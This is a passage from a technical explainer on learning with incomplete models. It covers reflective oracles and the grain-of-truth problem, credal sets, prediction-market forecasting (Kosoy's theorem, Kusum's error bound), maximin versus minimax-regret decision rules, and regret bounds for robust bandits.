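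The theorems also assume that the players have the oracle's true answers from the first round. If Bob stops the search early by a fixed rule, his strategy becomes computable, and Alice could learn to predict it if she had the true oracle. If both stop early, neither has the prior that the proof requires. Limit-computability means that an algorithm can approximate the strategies with guesses that eventually converge, but it doesn't bound the time this takes or the error from stopping early, and it gives no guarantee for two bounded agents.

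### Kosoy's three objections

When Kosoy proposed incomplete models in 2016, she credited reflective oracles with showing that the grain of truth problem is solvable in principle. But she doubted they would lead to the final answer, for three reasons.

**All the agents must use the same oracle, but many oracles exist.** Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a one-round game, some reflective oracle makes the players choose it. In a game where Alice and Bob each get 1 if they show the same side of a coin, one oracle leads both to show heads, another leads both to show tails, and a third has both toss their coins. If Alice's oracle favours heads and Bob's favours tails, both choose confidently but get nothing. Kosoy objected that choosing an oracle settles in advance which equilibrium the players will reach in every possible game, whereas real agents would have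 to negotiate. She also expected any bounded substitutes for the oracle to be far from unique.

The later work largely confirms this objection. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to see how to justify it. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also show that for any strategy, however complex, some reflective oracle puts that strategy in the class, because nothing constrains how an oracle treats a program that never finishes. Agreeing on an oracle could therefore mean agreeing on an unlimited amount of information before the game.

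The objection is weaker for agents that learn. The class contains every strategy with computable probabilities, whichever oracle Alice has, so over many rounds she would learn that Bob always shows tails. Which equilibrium two learners approach also depends on their priors and on what happens during play. The guarantee disappears only when Bob's behaviour depends on an oracle that Alice's cannot reproduce. But that is the case of two equally sophisticated agents, which the theory was meant to handle.

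**A reflective oracle may be useful only in games.** Kosoy expected good play to follow from a general ability to cope with environments more complex than the agent, and she could not see which realistic environments without other agents would require a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues offer one application outside games, an idealized agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own future actions, as it would anything else in the world, instead of planning them. It can do this consistently only if its model of itself allows for the strategy it actually follows, which a reflective oracle makes possible. But this application still involves an agent modeling a reasoner as powerful as itself. The oracle does not help with something like the weather, which is too complex to simulate and does no reasoning.

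**The oracle is uncomputable.** Kosoy considered this the least serious problem because someone might construct bounded versions, and she admitted she did not know how to build efficient agents with incomplete models either. The extended results still concern limit-computable strategies, so they do not provide a bounded version.

### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction further by giving agents beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. These agents treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. If Alice believes that Bob is a copy of her and will choose as she does, she expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so she cooperates.

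Meulemans and colleagues build such agents with reflective oracles and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single prediction, the prior-weighted average forecast of all programs that consult the oracle. The new device does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, but it requires all the agents to have the same prior, whereas agents who share an ordinary reflective oracle may have different ones. Each agent may also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it has to plan approximately, over a finite number of steps. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior allows only one such inductor. By Legg's argument, the inductor cannot be computable either.

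Their agents converge to a "subjective correlated embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since a cooperating Alice could gain 1 by defecting if Bob's action stayed the same. The agents also have to plan further and further ahead as play goes on. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a dogmatic prior for agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead, such as Self-AIXI. Under this prior, the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the prior contains a grain of truth.

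Under the new framework, agents can therefore cooperate in a single round, which Nash equilibrium rules out, but the framework requires a stricter sharing assumption. Two agents that rely on different oracles still have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

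## How can an agent learn a model that leaves part of the world open?

An agent can learn an incomplete model by choosing forecasts that no imaginary trader can exploit. Each candidate model has its own trader, which bets against the forecasts whenever they conflict with the model. If the model is true and the conflict continues, the trader's winnings grow without limit. Because the agent's forecasts rule out unlimited winnings, they must eventually agree with every true candidate model. Kosoy proved in 2017 that such forecasts exist. In 2026 Damini Kusum proved a limit on how often an idealized Bayesian agent's forecasts can conflict with a true model of a simple kind.

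### Sets of probabilities

Formally, an incomplete model is a credal set: a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means it contains its boundary. Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces to work by Levi in 1980 and Walley in 1991.

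For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. The model "Bob cooperates with probability at least 0.9" is the interval from 0.9 to 1. A complete model is a single point, and the interval from 0 to 1 rules nothing out. A distribution over two bits consists of four probabilities that add up to 1, so the distributions form a tetrahedron with corners at 00, 01, 10 and 11. Kosoy's two-bit model, in which the second bit differs from the first, is the edge between 01 and 10.

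A credal set can also limit certainty. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a model in which each of three possible readings has a probability of at least 0.1. The model covers any process, however complicated, observed through a sensor that gives a random reading 30 percent of the time.

To mix two incomplete models, the agent takes one distribution from each, averages them with fixed weights, and collects the averages for every possible pair of distributions. Suppose Alice gives weight 1/2 to the model "the two bits differ" and 1/2 to the complete model "both bits are fair coin tosses". The first model allows the probability of 01, called q, to be anything from 0 to 1.

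| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bits differ | 0 | q | 1 − q | 0 |
| Two coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equal mixture | 1/8 | 1/8 + q/2 | 5/8 − q/2 | 1/8 |

In the mixture, the bits differ with probability exactly 3/4, but the probability of 01 can be anything from 1/8 to 5/8. The mixture therefore combines ordinary uncertainty about which model is right with Knightian uncertainty inside one of them.

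Learning is harder than mixing. Suppose Alice sees that the first bit is 0. To update her weights by Bayes' rule, she needs the probability each model gave this observation. The coin-toss model gave it 1/2, but the model "the bits differ" leaves its probability unspecified. If we call that probability q, her new weight on "the bits differ" is q/(q + 1/2), which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. She therefore can't use Bayes' rule to determine whether the observation supports the model.

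### Programs that leave bits open

Kosoy's 2016 proposal represents incomplete models as programs. Each program reads the history so far and outputs the next observation. It can toss fair coins and read bits from an oracle. The oracle is a string of bits to which the agent assigns no probabilities, and unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't answer questions. The program must finish with probability 1 for every string. With any given string, the program defines a complete model, and the incomplete model consists of all these complete models and their mixtures.

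The program for "the two bits differ" reads one oracle bit, outputs it, and then outputs its opposite. The program for Alice's model of Bob, "as long as Alice has cooperated from the start, Bob defects at most once in any hundred rounds", reads an oracle bit to decide whether Bob defects. After a defection, it makes him cooperate for the next 99 rounds before it reads another bit. If Alice ever defects, it takes all his later moves from the oracle. This program needs only 101 internal states, one for each number of compulsory rounds left, from 0 to 99, and one for play after Alice has defected.

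The real Bob may have billions of states, but the process by which he decides to defect enters the model only as oracle bits, which the program doesn't have to compute. A limit on the program's time or memory therefore restricts the complexity of the constraint but not of Bob. Alice and Bob can each hold a true model of the other that is much simpler than the agent it describes, so the step-counting argument against mutual simulation doesn't apply to them.

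Kosoy suggested that a designer could also limit how many coins the program tosses and how many oracle bits it reads. With such limits in place, it helps to let the program keep a hidden memory between rounds. A program with unlimited time could reread the whole history every round, but keeping a counter takes much less computation.

### How Bayesian mixing can miss a simple rule

A complete model that contains the right rule can still lose credibility because of the probabilities it assigns to everything the rule leaves open. This can be a problem for Alice if she tries to avoid credal sets by spreading her prior over many complete models that contain the rule she is looking for.

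Suppose Alice watches a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. She starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the odd bits are fair coin tosses and the even bits copy them. Under the second, every bit is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In the real sequence, every hundredth pair is 11 and the rest are 00.

Each 00 has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.81 under the second. By the hundredth pair, the odds favour the second by more than 10²⁰ to one. Then an odd bit comes up 1, and Alice gives only a 10 percent chance that the next bit will be 1, although the copying rule has never failed. She will repeat this mistake every hundred pairs forever, because she has all but discarded the first hypothesis, which has the right copying rule but is wrong about the odd bits.

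A bigger prior helps in this case. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, mixes the outputs of all programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A short program prints Alice's whole sequence, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict it. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the sequence comes from a computable distribution. But the guarantee doesn't cover a sequence whose odd bits follow no computable distribution, even if the even bits still copy the odd ones.

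Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that the standard version of Solomonoff induction can fail on such a sequence, a question experts had been unable to settle for six years. The failure comes from programs that print a few bits and then nothing more. No general method can identify all of them, so the predictor always assigns some probability to the sequence being about to end. Lattimore and colleagues built a sequence by repeatedly choosing the opposite of any next bit to which the predictor gave more than a tiny weight. This sequence keeps reaching points where programs that print nothing more have almost all the remaining weight. They then wrote every bit twice, so that these programs stop halfway through a pair. As a result, at infinitely many even positions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct bit falls short of 1 by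 at least a fixed amount.

The failure is limited, since the probability of the correct bit never falls below some positive constant. The predictor does learn the rule if it divides its two forecasts by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that this normalized version learns any computable rule that is always right when it makes a prediction. Their proof relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians.

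However, the normalized version may learn slowly. The predictor's error on each bit is the probability it gave to the wrong value. For a computable sequence with a k-bit description, these errors add up to at most about 0.69k over the infinite sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, showed that with repeated bits, the errors at the even positions can add up to infinity even though they shrink to zero. Their total grows slowly, at most a little faster than the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length. The squares of the errors have a finite total, but the proven bound on it roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the rule's description. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a much better bound is possible.

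They also discuss a version of the predictor that takes the odd bits as given instead of forecasting them. Its total error stays finite. But its designer has to know beforehand which bits to leave open, and Alice doesn't know in advance which of Bob's moves she can predict.

### Forecasts as prices

The market method lets a rule compete without odds for anything else. Its simplest form is a betting game that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer studied in 2005. In Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive Forecasting*, a bettor first announces how many shares in an event he would buy or sell at each possible price. A share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster then names a price, which serves as the forecast probability. There are three cases:

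- If the bettor would trade nothing at some price, the forecaster names that price.
- If he would buy at every price, the forecaster names 1, and the shares can never pay more than he gave for them.
- If he would sell at every price, the forecaster names 0, and he receives nothing for them.

The bettor never makes money. This requires only that his demand change continuously with the price, so that it can't jump from buying to selling without passing through zero.

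The continuity condition lets a forecaster cope with a contrarian. Suppose Bob cooperates whenever Alice's forecast of cooperation is below one half, and defects otherwise. Every forecast she could make looks wrong, as in Legg's construction. Vovk and colleagues point out that their method's forecasts would approach one half. Bob's behaviour changes abruptly at that point, but a bettor whose demand is continuous can't exploit the change.

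To see how a market learns, suppose a share pays 1 if Bob cooperates. One trader has the model "the probability is at least 0.9" and buys in proportion to how far the price is below 0.9. Another has the model "the probability is at most 0.5" and sells in proportion to how far the price is above 0.5. Each trader also bets in proportion to their wealth. If they are equally rich, their trades balance at a price of 0.7, which is Alice's forecast.

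Suppose Bob really cooperates 95 percent of the time. For each unit of wealth, the first trader buys 0.2 shares at 0.7 that are worth 0.95 on average, so she gains 5 percent a round. The second trader loses the same amount. When the first is nine times as rich as the second, the price is 0.86, and it approaches 0.9 as the second trader's wealth runs out, without either trader needing a complete model of Bob. It doesn't reach 0.95, because the first trader has no reason to bet once the price is inside her interval.

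The forecasts can only be as good as the traders. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example where the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. The method then predicts that each bit will equal the previous one. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, which is close to the best any forecaster can do, but the individual forecasts may be useless. If Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, every forecast after the first is wrong. To do better, the market needs a trader that detects the alternation.

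### From logical inductors to Kosoy's theorem

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues built a much larger market in *Logical Induction* (2016) to give probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares in these statements. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a rule for setting prices that no such trader can exploit. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if the prices did not reflect a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could use that pattern to exploit the market.

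*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) briefly sketches why such prices exist. The idea is to pool all the traders into one and set prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. If a single trader could exploit the market, its share of the pool would grow until the pool was exploiting the market too. The other traders' losses can't prevent this, because each trader stops when its budget runs out.

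In a short sketch from 2017, Kosoy proposed using this kind of market to forecast an environment. Its shares would pay according to what the agent later observes, and each incomplete model would have its own trader. Suppose the model is "the two bits differ" and the market gives this a probability of 0.8. The trader pays 0.8 for a share that pays 1 if the bits differ. Its expected profit is 0.2 under every distribution in the credal set, so the trade doesn't depend on whether 01 or 10 is more likely.

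A bet of this kind always exists when a forecast lies outside a credal set, because the set is closed and convex. A flat surface can separate any such set from a point outside it. Here the point is the forecast, and the surface corresponds to a bet whose expected payoff is higher under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. Convexity matters because a bet that is profitable under two distributions is also profitable under any mixture of them, so no single bet could exploit a forecast that lay in a gap between members of the set.

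Kosoy turned the sketch into a theorem. The agent has a countable list of incomplete models and forecasts the whole infinite future after each observation. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, the distance between the forecasts and that model shrinks to zero with probability 1. Several models may be true at once, and the forecasts approach each of them. The environment may choose adversarially among the possibilities a model allows, and may even react to the forecasts.

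The proof gives each model a series of traders with smaller and smaller tolerances. A trader bets only when the forecast differs from the model by more than the trader's tolerance, and each bet has an expected profit of at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. To avoid running out of money, the trader waits until its old bets are nearly settled before making new ones. If the model is true, then with probability 1 the trader's losses are bounded, and its profit grows without limit if it keeps making sizeable bets forever.

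Kosoy gives each trader a limited budget and a weight in the pool. The weights fall quickly enough to keep the pool's total possible loss finite. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that after every history there is a forecast against which the pool can't gain, whatever happens next. No trader can therefore profit without limit, so the bets of a trader with a true model must shrink to zero. This can happen only if the forecasts come within that trader's tolerance.

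The theorem measures distance by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, or earth mover's distance. Two distributions are close if they give nearly the same expected value to every bounded quantity that doesn't change abruptly from one possible future to another. In Kosoy's example with repeated bits, a disagreement about the next bit counts fully, one about the bit after that counts half as much, and so on. These weights are reset at each step, so the forecaster can't succeed merely because most of the sequence is already in the past. Alice's confidence that the copying rule will hold any fixed number of pairs ahead, such as a thousand, therefore approaches certainty.

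This is weaker than the merging of beliefs in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers events that depend on the whole infinite future. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show how large this difference can be for the Solomonoff predictor. In some sequences whose even bits are always 0, the predictor becomes nearly certain that the next even bit will be 0, yet the product of the probabilities it gives to 0 at all later even bits is zero.

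Kosoy's theorem also gives no rate, so Alice can't calculate how many rounds the forecasts will take to approach the model, though they eventually do. Kosoy deliberately left out the amount of computation required, and the fixed-point theorem proves that a suitable forecast exists without providing a practical way to find it.

### A limit on the number of misses

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a bound on the total error for a narrower class of models. After each history, such a model gives computable lower and upper limits, l and u, on the probability that the next bit is 1. Alice's one-in-a-hundred rule has this form. If 1 means that Bob cooperates, then l = u = 1 for 99 rounds after each of Bob's defections, as long as Alice has always cooperated. At all other times, l = 0 and u = 1.

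Kusum replaces the market with a Bayesian predictor that mixes all the strategies available to programs with access to a reflective oracle. The predictor itself belongs to this class, so a program in the class can copy its forecasts and change only some of them. This avoids the problem Alice had with her two hypotheses. A hypothesis that copies the predictor's probabilities for the odd bits doesn't have to specify its own, and it predicts those bits exactly as well as the predictor does, whatever they turn out to be.

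The proof compares the predictor with such a hypothesis:

1. **Clip the forecast.** The comparison hypothesis copies the predictor's forecast if it lies between l and u. If not, it moves the forecast to the nearer limit.
2. **Compare log losses.** The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The clipped hypothesis is in the Bayesian mixture, with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits, plus a constant. So on any sequence, the predictor's total log loss can exceed that of the clipped hypothesis by at most B ln 2.
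3. **Bound the error.** If the model is true, clipping always moves a forecast towards the true probability. When it moves the forecast by a distance d, it lowers the expected log loss by at least 2d². The expected sum of all the 2d² is therefore at most B ln 2.

Suppose the forecast is 0.7, the model's lower limit is 0.9, and the true probability is 0.95. Clipping the forecast to 0.9 lowers the expected log loss by about 0.18, more than the 0.08 required in the third step. If B is 100 bits, the total expected reduction from clipping is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. Each miss of at least 0.2 accounts for at least 0.08 of that total, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 870 over the infinite sequence. For misses of more than 0.1, the limit is 69.3/0.02, or about 3,470.

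These numbers have to include the constant, which depends on the predictor and the programming language for the descriptions and could be large. The bound also doesn't determine when the misses will occur. If a rule applies only in rare situations, Alice may still be making mistakes about it after a million rounds.

Even so, the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the model's description, while the bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved for the ordinary normalized predictor grows exponentially with that length. The difference comes from the oracle, because without it no program can compute the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts, so the clipped hypothesis might not be among the programs that the predictor mixes.

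Kusum extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits. For ten bits, the bound becomes ten times as large and the description needs four more bits, which together raise the limit from 3,470 to about 36,000. The theorem also covers rules that give exact probabilities for some bits and leave the rest open. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalized Solomonoff predictor could learn such rules. Kusum's answer applies only to the predictor with the oracle.

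Bob doesn't need to share Alice's oracle, because the theorem holds for every distribution that satisfies the limits, including ones that no program with her oracle could produce. For forecasting, this removes Kosoy's objection that all the agents must use the same oracle. But Alice still needs an oracle that no program can compute, so the theorem doesn't provide a method for a bounded agent.

### Calibration on every sequence

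Kusum also proves that the predictor satisfies a form of calibration. Suppose Alice looks only at the rounds in which the predictor gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of this range. If the total weight of these rounds grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s among them eventually comes as close as she likes to the range from 0.6 to 0.7. This holds for every sequence, however it was generated. Earlier, Dawid had shown that a Bayesian predictor is calibrated with probability 1 according to its own beliefs, but this doesn't guarantee calibration if those beliefs are wrong.

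The proof uses the same kind of comparison. If the forecasts in this range were persistently too low, the log loss of a hypothesis that raised them slightly would fall further and further below the predictor's. The gap would eventually exceed the fixed limit for any hypothesis in the mixture.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. If Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated. Under the theorem about intervals, Alice's forecasts must instead approach certainty about each move, because a short program can describe the alternation as a model.

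### Actions never tried

Like Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, these are theorems about forecasting what happens, not about what would follow from actions the agent never tries.

In Kusum's theorem, this follows from the definition of a true model. For each history, the probability that the history occurs and a 1 follows must lie between l times and u times the probability of the history. If the history never occurs, all three quantities are zero, so the condition holds for any l and u. If Alice defects in every round, the models "if Alice cooperates ten times in a row, Bob cooperates next" and "if Alice cooperates ten times in a row, Bob defects next" are therefore both true in this sense. Her forecasts can satisfy the theorem for both models and still be completely wrong about how Bob would respond to cooperation.

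A market has the same limitation, since a trader who correctly predicts Bob's response can't make money on it if Alice never gives Bob the chance to respond. In a 2017 sketch, Kosoy acknowledged that a realistic agent would need to explore. Trying out a whole long-term plan can sacrifice too much reward, so Kosoy hoped that more cautious exploration would be enough for weaker guarantees, especially if the agent could consult a human expert.

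## How should an agent act on a model that leaves things open?

An agent with incomplete models should prepare separately for the worst case that each model allows, and use the evidence to decide between the models. This answer combines two older rules for choosing without definite probabilities. Under maximin expected utility, the agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff in the worst case. Under minimax regret, it picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best option available. Kosoy's 2016 proposal used minimax regret, while infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that grew out of it, uses maximin.

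### Two rules, one example

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. The robot has no probabilities for the two cases. It can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or check the box before deciding. Checking lowers its utility by 4,999.

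| | Payoff if 1 is broken | Payoff if 10 are broken | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

A maximin robot goes back, because that is the only choice that can't lose anything. A minimax-regret robot checks, because checking never leaves it more than 4,999 short of the best choice.

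Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin from axioms about preferences, and Hayashi and Stoye did the same for minimax regret over a set of distributions. Unlike maximin, minimax regret can change its choice between two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the robot gets a fourth option, a gamble that wins or loses twice as much as continuing. The worst regret is now 10,000 for continuing, 14,999 for checking, and 20,000 for going back or gambling. The robot therefore switches from checking to continuing, even though it does not choose the gamble, while a maximin robot still goes back.

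This makes it hard to act step by step. Suppose the gamble is available only for the next minute. The robot lets it pass and plans to continue, but once the gamble is gone, the robot prefers to check. It has changed its mind without learning anything. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain procrastination in a similar way, with a student who always plans to start studying tomorrow. They prove that an agent that learns nothing new can avoid such reversals by continuing to compare its options with the ones it has given up. If it does learn something, its preferences may still reverse. Kosoy's 2016 agents, called "Bayes-Savage" agents after the statistician Leonard Savage, avoided the problem by choosing a complete policy at the start and never reconsidering it.

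Maximin agents can also reverse their plans when they learn something. Suppose Bob secretly writes down heads or tails. A referee then tosses a fair coin and tells Alice only whether the result matches what Bob wrote. Alice can then buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Beforehand, she plans to buy the ticket whatever the referee says, because doing so earns 0.1 on average. But if the referee says "match", the coin landed heads only if Bob wrote heads. In the worst case he wrote tails, so Alice refuses to buy. If the referee says "no match", the worst case is that Bob wrote heads, so she also refuses.

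The two refusals rely on opposite assumptions about Bob. If he wrote tails, the ticket loses after a match but wins after a mismatch, and the original plan accounted for both. When Alice updates every distribution in her set on the referee's answer, she no longer considers the case that didn't happen.

Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that maximin agents never reverse their plans if their set of probability distributions is "rectangular". Roughly, this means that the set contains every combination of a distribution over what the agent will learn next with distributions over what follows each observation. Halpern and Leung note that this condition often fails in practice. Alice could add the missing combinations to her set, but in one of them the coin always lands tails, although she knows it is fair. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* makes consistent updating its first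 requirement. The theory's developers found no good update rule for plain sets of environments, so they moved to more general objects.

### Why the best choice may be a coin toss

Suppose the robot can't check the box. Continuing and going back both have a worst-case regret of 10,000. If the robot tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected regret is 5,000 whichever state the cupcakes are in, so minimax regret requires it to randomize. In effect, the robot is playing against an opponent who picks the state of the cupcakes to maximize the robot's regret, and who can exploit any definite choice. Kosoy considered this unsurprising, since agents that are supposed to reach Nash equilibria must sometimes randomize.

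Maximin can require randomizing too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which people pay less to bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls than on one with 50 of each. Maximin explains this preference. Suppose the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black. But if the player tosses a coin to choose the colour, she wins half the time whatever the mix, so the bet is worth $50. This works only if the mix can't depend on how the coin lands.

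### Why one large set learns nothing

Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 990 cupcakes are intact. If ten were broken, they would have to be exactly the last ten, which is extremely unlikely. But updating each distribution separately doesn't change the maximin robot's decision. The set still contains the hypothesis that ten are broken, which still assigns probability 1 to ten being broken, so the robot goes back.

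The same thing happens in a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Suppose Alice has two slot machines that each pay 1 with some fixed, unknown probability and otherwise pay nothing. If she puts every possibility into one set, the set includes the case in which neither machine ever pays. Every strategy earns 0 in that case, so maximin rates them all equally. Even if the left machine pays in 90 of its first 100 rounds and the right one in only 10, maximin rates a strategy that then stays with the left machine the same as one that switches to the right. Updating doesn't help, because a machine that pays with probability one in a billion could have produced the 90 wins.

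Minimax regret handles this better. If the left-hand machine pays with probability 0.9 and the right-hand one with probability 0.1, a strategy that settles on the right-hand machine earns 0.8 less per round, on average, than the best strategy. To keep its worst-case regret small, the agent must try both machines and then favour the one that pays more. This was one reason Kosoy originally chose minimax regret.

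Halpern and Leung propose giving each distribution a weight and lowering it when the distribution predicts the evidence badly. For example, after the first 100 cupcakes are found intact, the hypothesis that ten are broken has about 0.38 times the weight of the other hypothesis. They warn that this method is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable. Bob may change his behaviour in response to Alice's, so the method is unsuitable for modelling him.

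The later theory keeps many separate incomplete models instead of merging them into one set. One model might be that the left machine pays at least 0.7 on average, and another that the right machine does. Each has a value of 0.7. Alice's strategy must eventually earn about 0.7 a round if either model is true, so she can't ignore the evidence about which one it is. She assumes the worst only about what a model leaves open. The result is maximin within each model and a form of minimax regret between models, with each model's value as the benchmark.

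### Robust bandits

Kosoy's thesis turned this idea into a learning problem called the imprecise bandit, later renamed the robust bandit. A model assigns each arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true model allows for that arm. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

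Kosoy and Pathak write the value of a model as V = maxₓ min_P E[r], where x ranges over the arms, P over the distributions the model allows for x, and r is the reward. The regret after T rounds is T·V minus the learner's expected total reward. If the true model has a value of 0.7 and Alice's expected total over 1,000 rounds is 650, her regret is 50. If several models are true and her regret is low against all of them, her expected reward per round is about as good as the highest of their values.

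The adversary sees the arm before choosing, so the agent can't surprise it by picking an arm at random. To model a game such as matching pennies, Kosoy makes each mixed strategy an arm. The adversary then knows how likely Alice is to play heads, but not whether she will.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the light settings, and a small change in the lights might cause a sudden change in behaviour. The model constrains only the total, so the city wants the settings whose worst-case split gives the best result.

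The robust benchmark can be easier to meet than the more common benchmark, the best action in hindsight. Suppose the true model guarantees at least 0.7 a round from the left arm and 0.5 from the right, but the right arm yields 0.9 every round. If Alice always plays left and gets 0.7 a round, she has zero regret against the robust benchmark of 0.7, but she gets 0.2 a round less than the best action in hindsight would have given her.

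In return, the robust benchmark remains achievable in some cases where low regret in hindsight does not. With infinitely many arms, low regret in hindsight usually requires an arm's reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, and the drivers might violate this condition. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) also cites a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, a result that does not apply to the robust benchmark.

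An arm can also be a policy for a whole episode, so the robust benchmark can account for Bob's reactions. If the true model is that Bob plays tit for tat in each ten-round episode, constant defection no longer has zero regret.

### How fast an agent can learn

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the models that still fit the data and picks the one with the highest value. It plays that model's best arm until it has enough data to rule out a substantial part of the list, then repeats this with the models that remain. This optimism leads to little regret in the long run. If the arm yields the reward the model guarantees, there is no regret, and if it keeps yielding less, the average outcome rules out the model.

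The regret bound grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. It requires four conditions:

- A model constrains only the expected outcome of each arm.
- These constraints are linear equations, such as "the two kinds of trip add up to 0.6 on average".
- The reward changes gradually with the outcome and is a convex function of it.
- A fixed, finite number Z of parameters describes all the models, and they enter the equations linearly.

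The bound also gets worse if the set of outcomes that a model allows meets the edge of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle, because a small error in the equations can then change the allowed set greatly. Kosoy proved that any bound of this kind must depend on this angle.

The regret grows only logarithmically in T if there is also a minimum gap g between models. This means that whenever an overoptimistic model recommends an arm that is not the best under the true model, the expected outcomes the two models allow for that arm differ by at least g. The learner can then refute the wrong model quickly.

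The condition about equations excludes many natural models, including "Bob cooperates with probability at least 0.9". A better proof would not fix this in general, because Kosoy constructed a family of problems with infinitely many arms in which the models approach inequalities and any algorithm's regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. For D = 21 this is T^0.9, and at that rate cutting the average regret to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. Inequalities cause less trouble when there are only finitely many arms.

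Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory that allows any credal sets, including ones defined by inequalities. It uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for complete models. Suppose the learner has a forecast for every arm and considers all the models that nearly agree with the forecast on the arms the learner is likely to play. Roughly, the coefficient is the most the learner could fall short of the value of any of these models if it chooses its arms as well as possible. If the coefficient is small, the learner either earns nearly the value of the true model or gets evidence that its forecast is wrong.

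Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times Tᵖ for some p < 1. A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the permitted disagreement and the forecast errors add up slowly enough. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power.

The forecasts come from a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 theorem, but this market also needs a pessimist, a trader who bets that the forecast rewards are too high. Suppose that under the true model an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's trader has no reason to bet against it, but it could lead the learner to choose the wrong arm. The pessimist makes money by betting against the forecast until it comes down.

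For a finite list of n models, the total squared error of the forecasts, measured by Hellinger distance, is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1−δ. If δ is 1 percent, the limit is about 12 for a thousand models and only about 19 for a million.

This table compares the main bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors in the √T bounds and factors that depend on the geometry of the models, the number of equations and the size of the rewards:

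| Result | Setting | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations | Z²√T |
| Kosoy | Linear equations with a gap g | Z⁴ ln T / g |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear equations | Z√T |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) |

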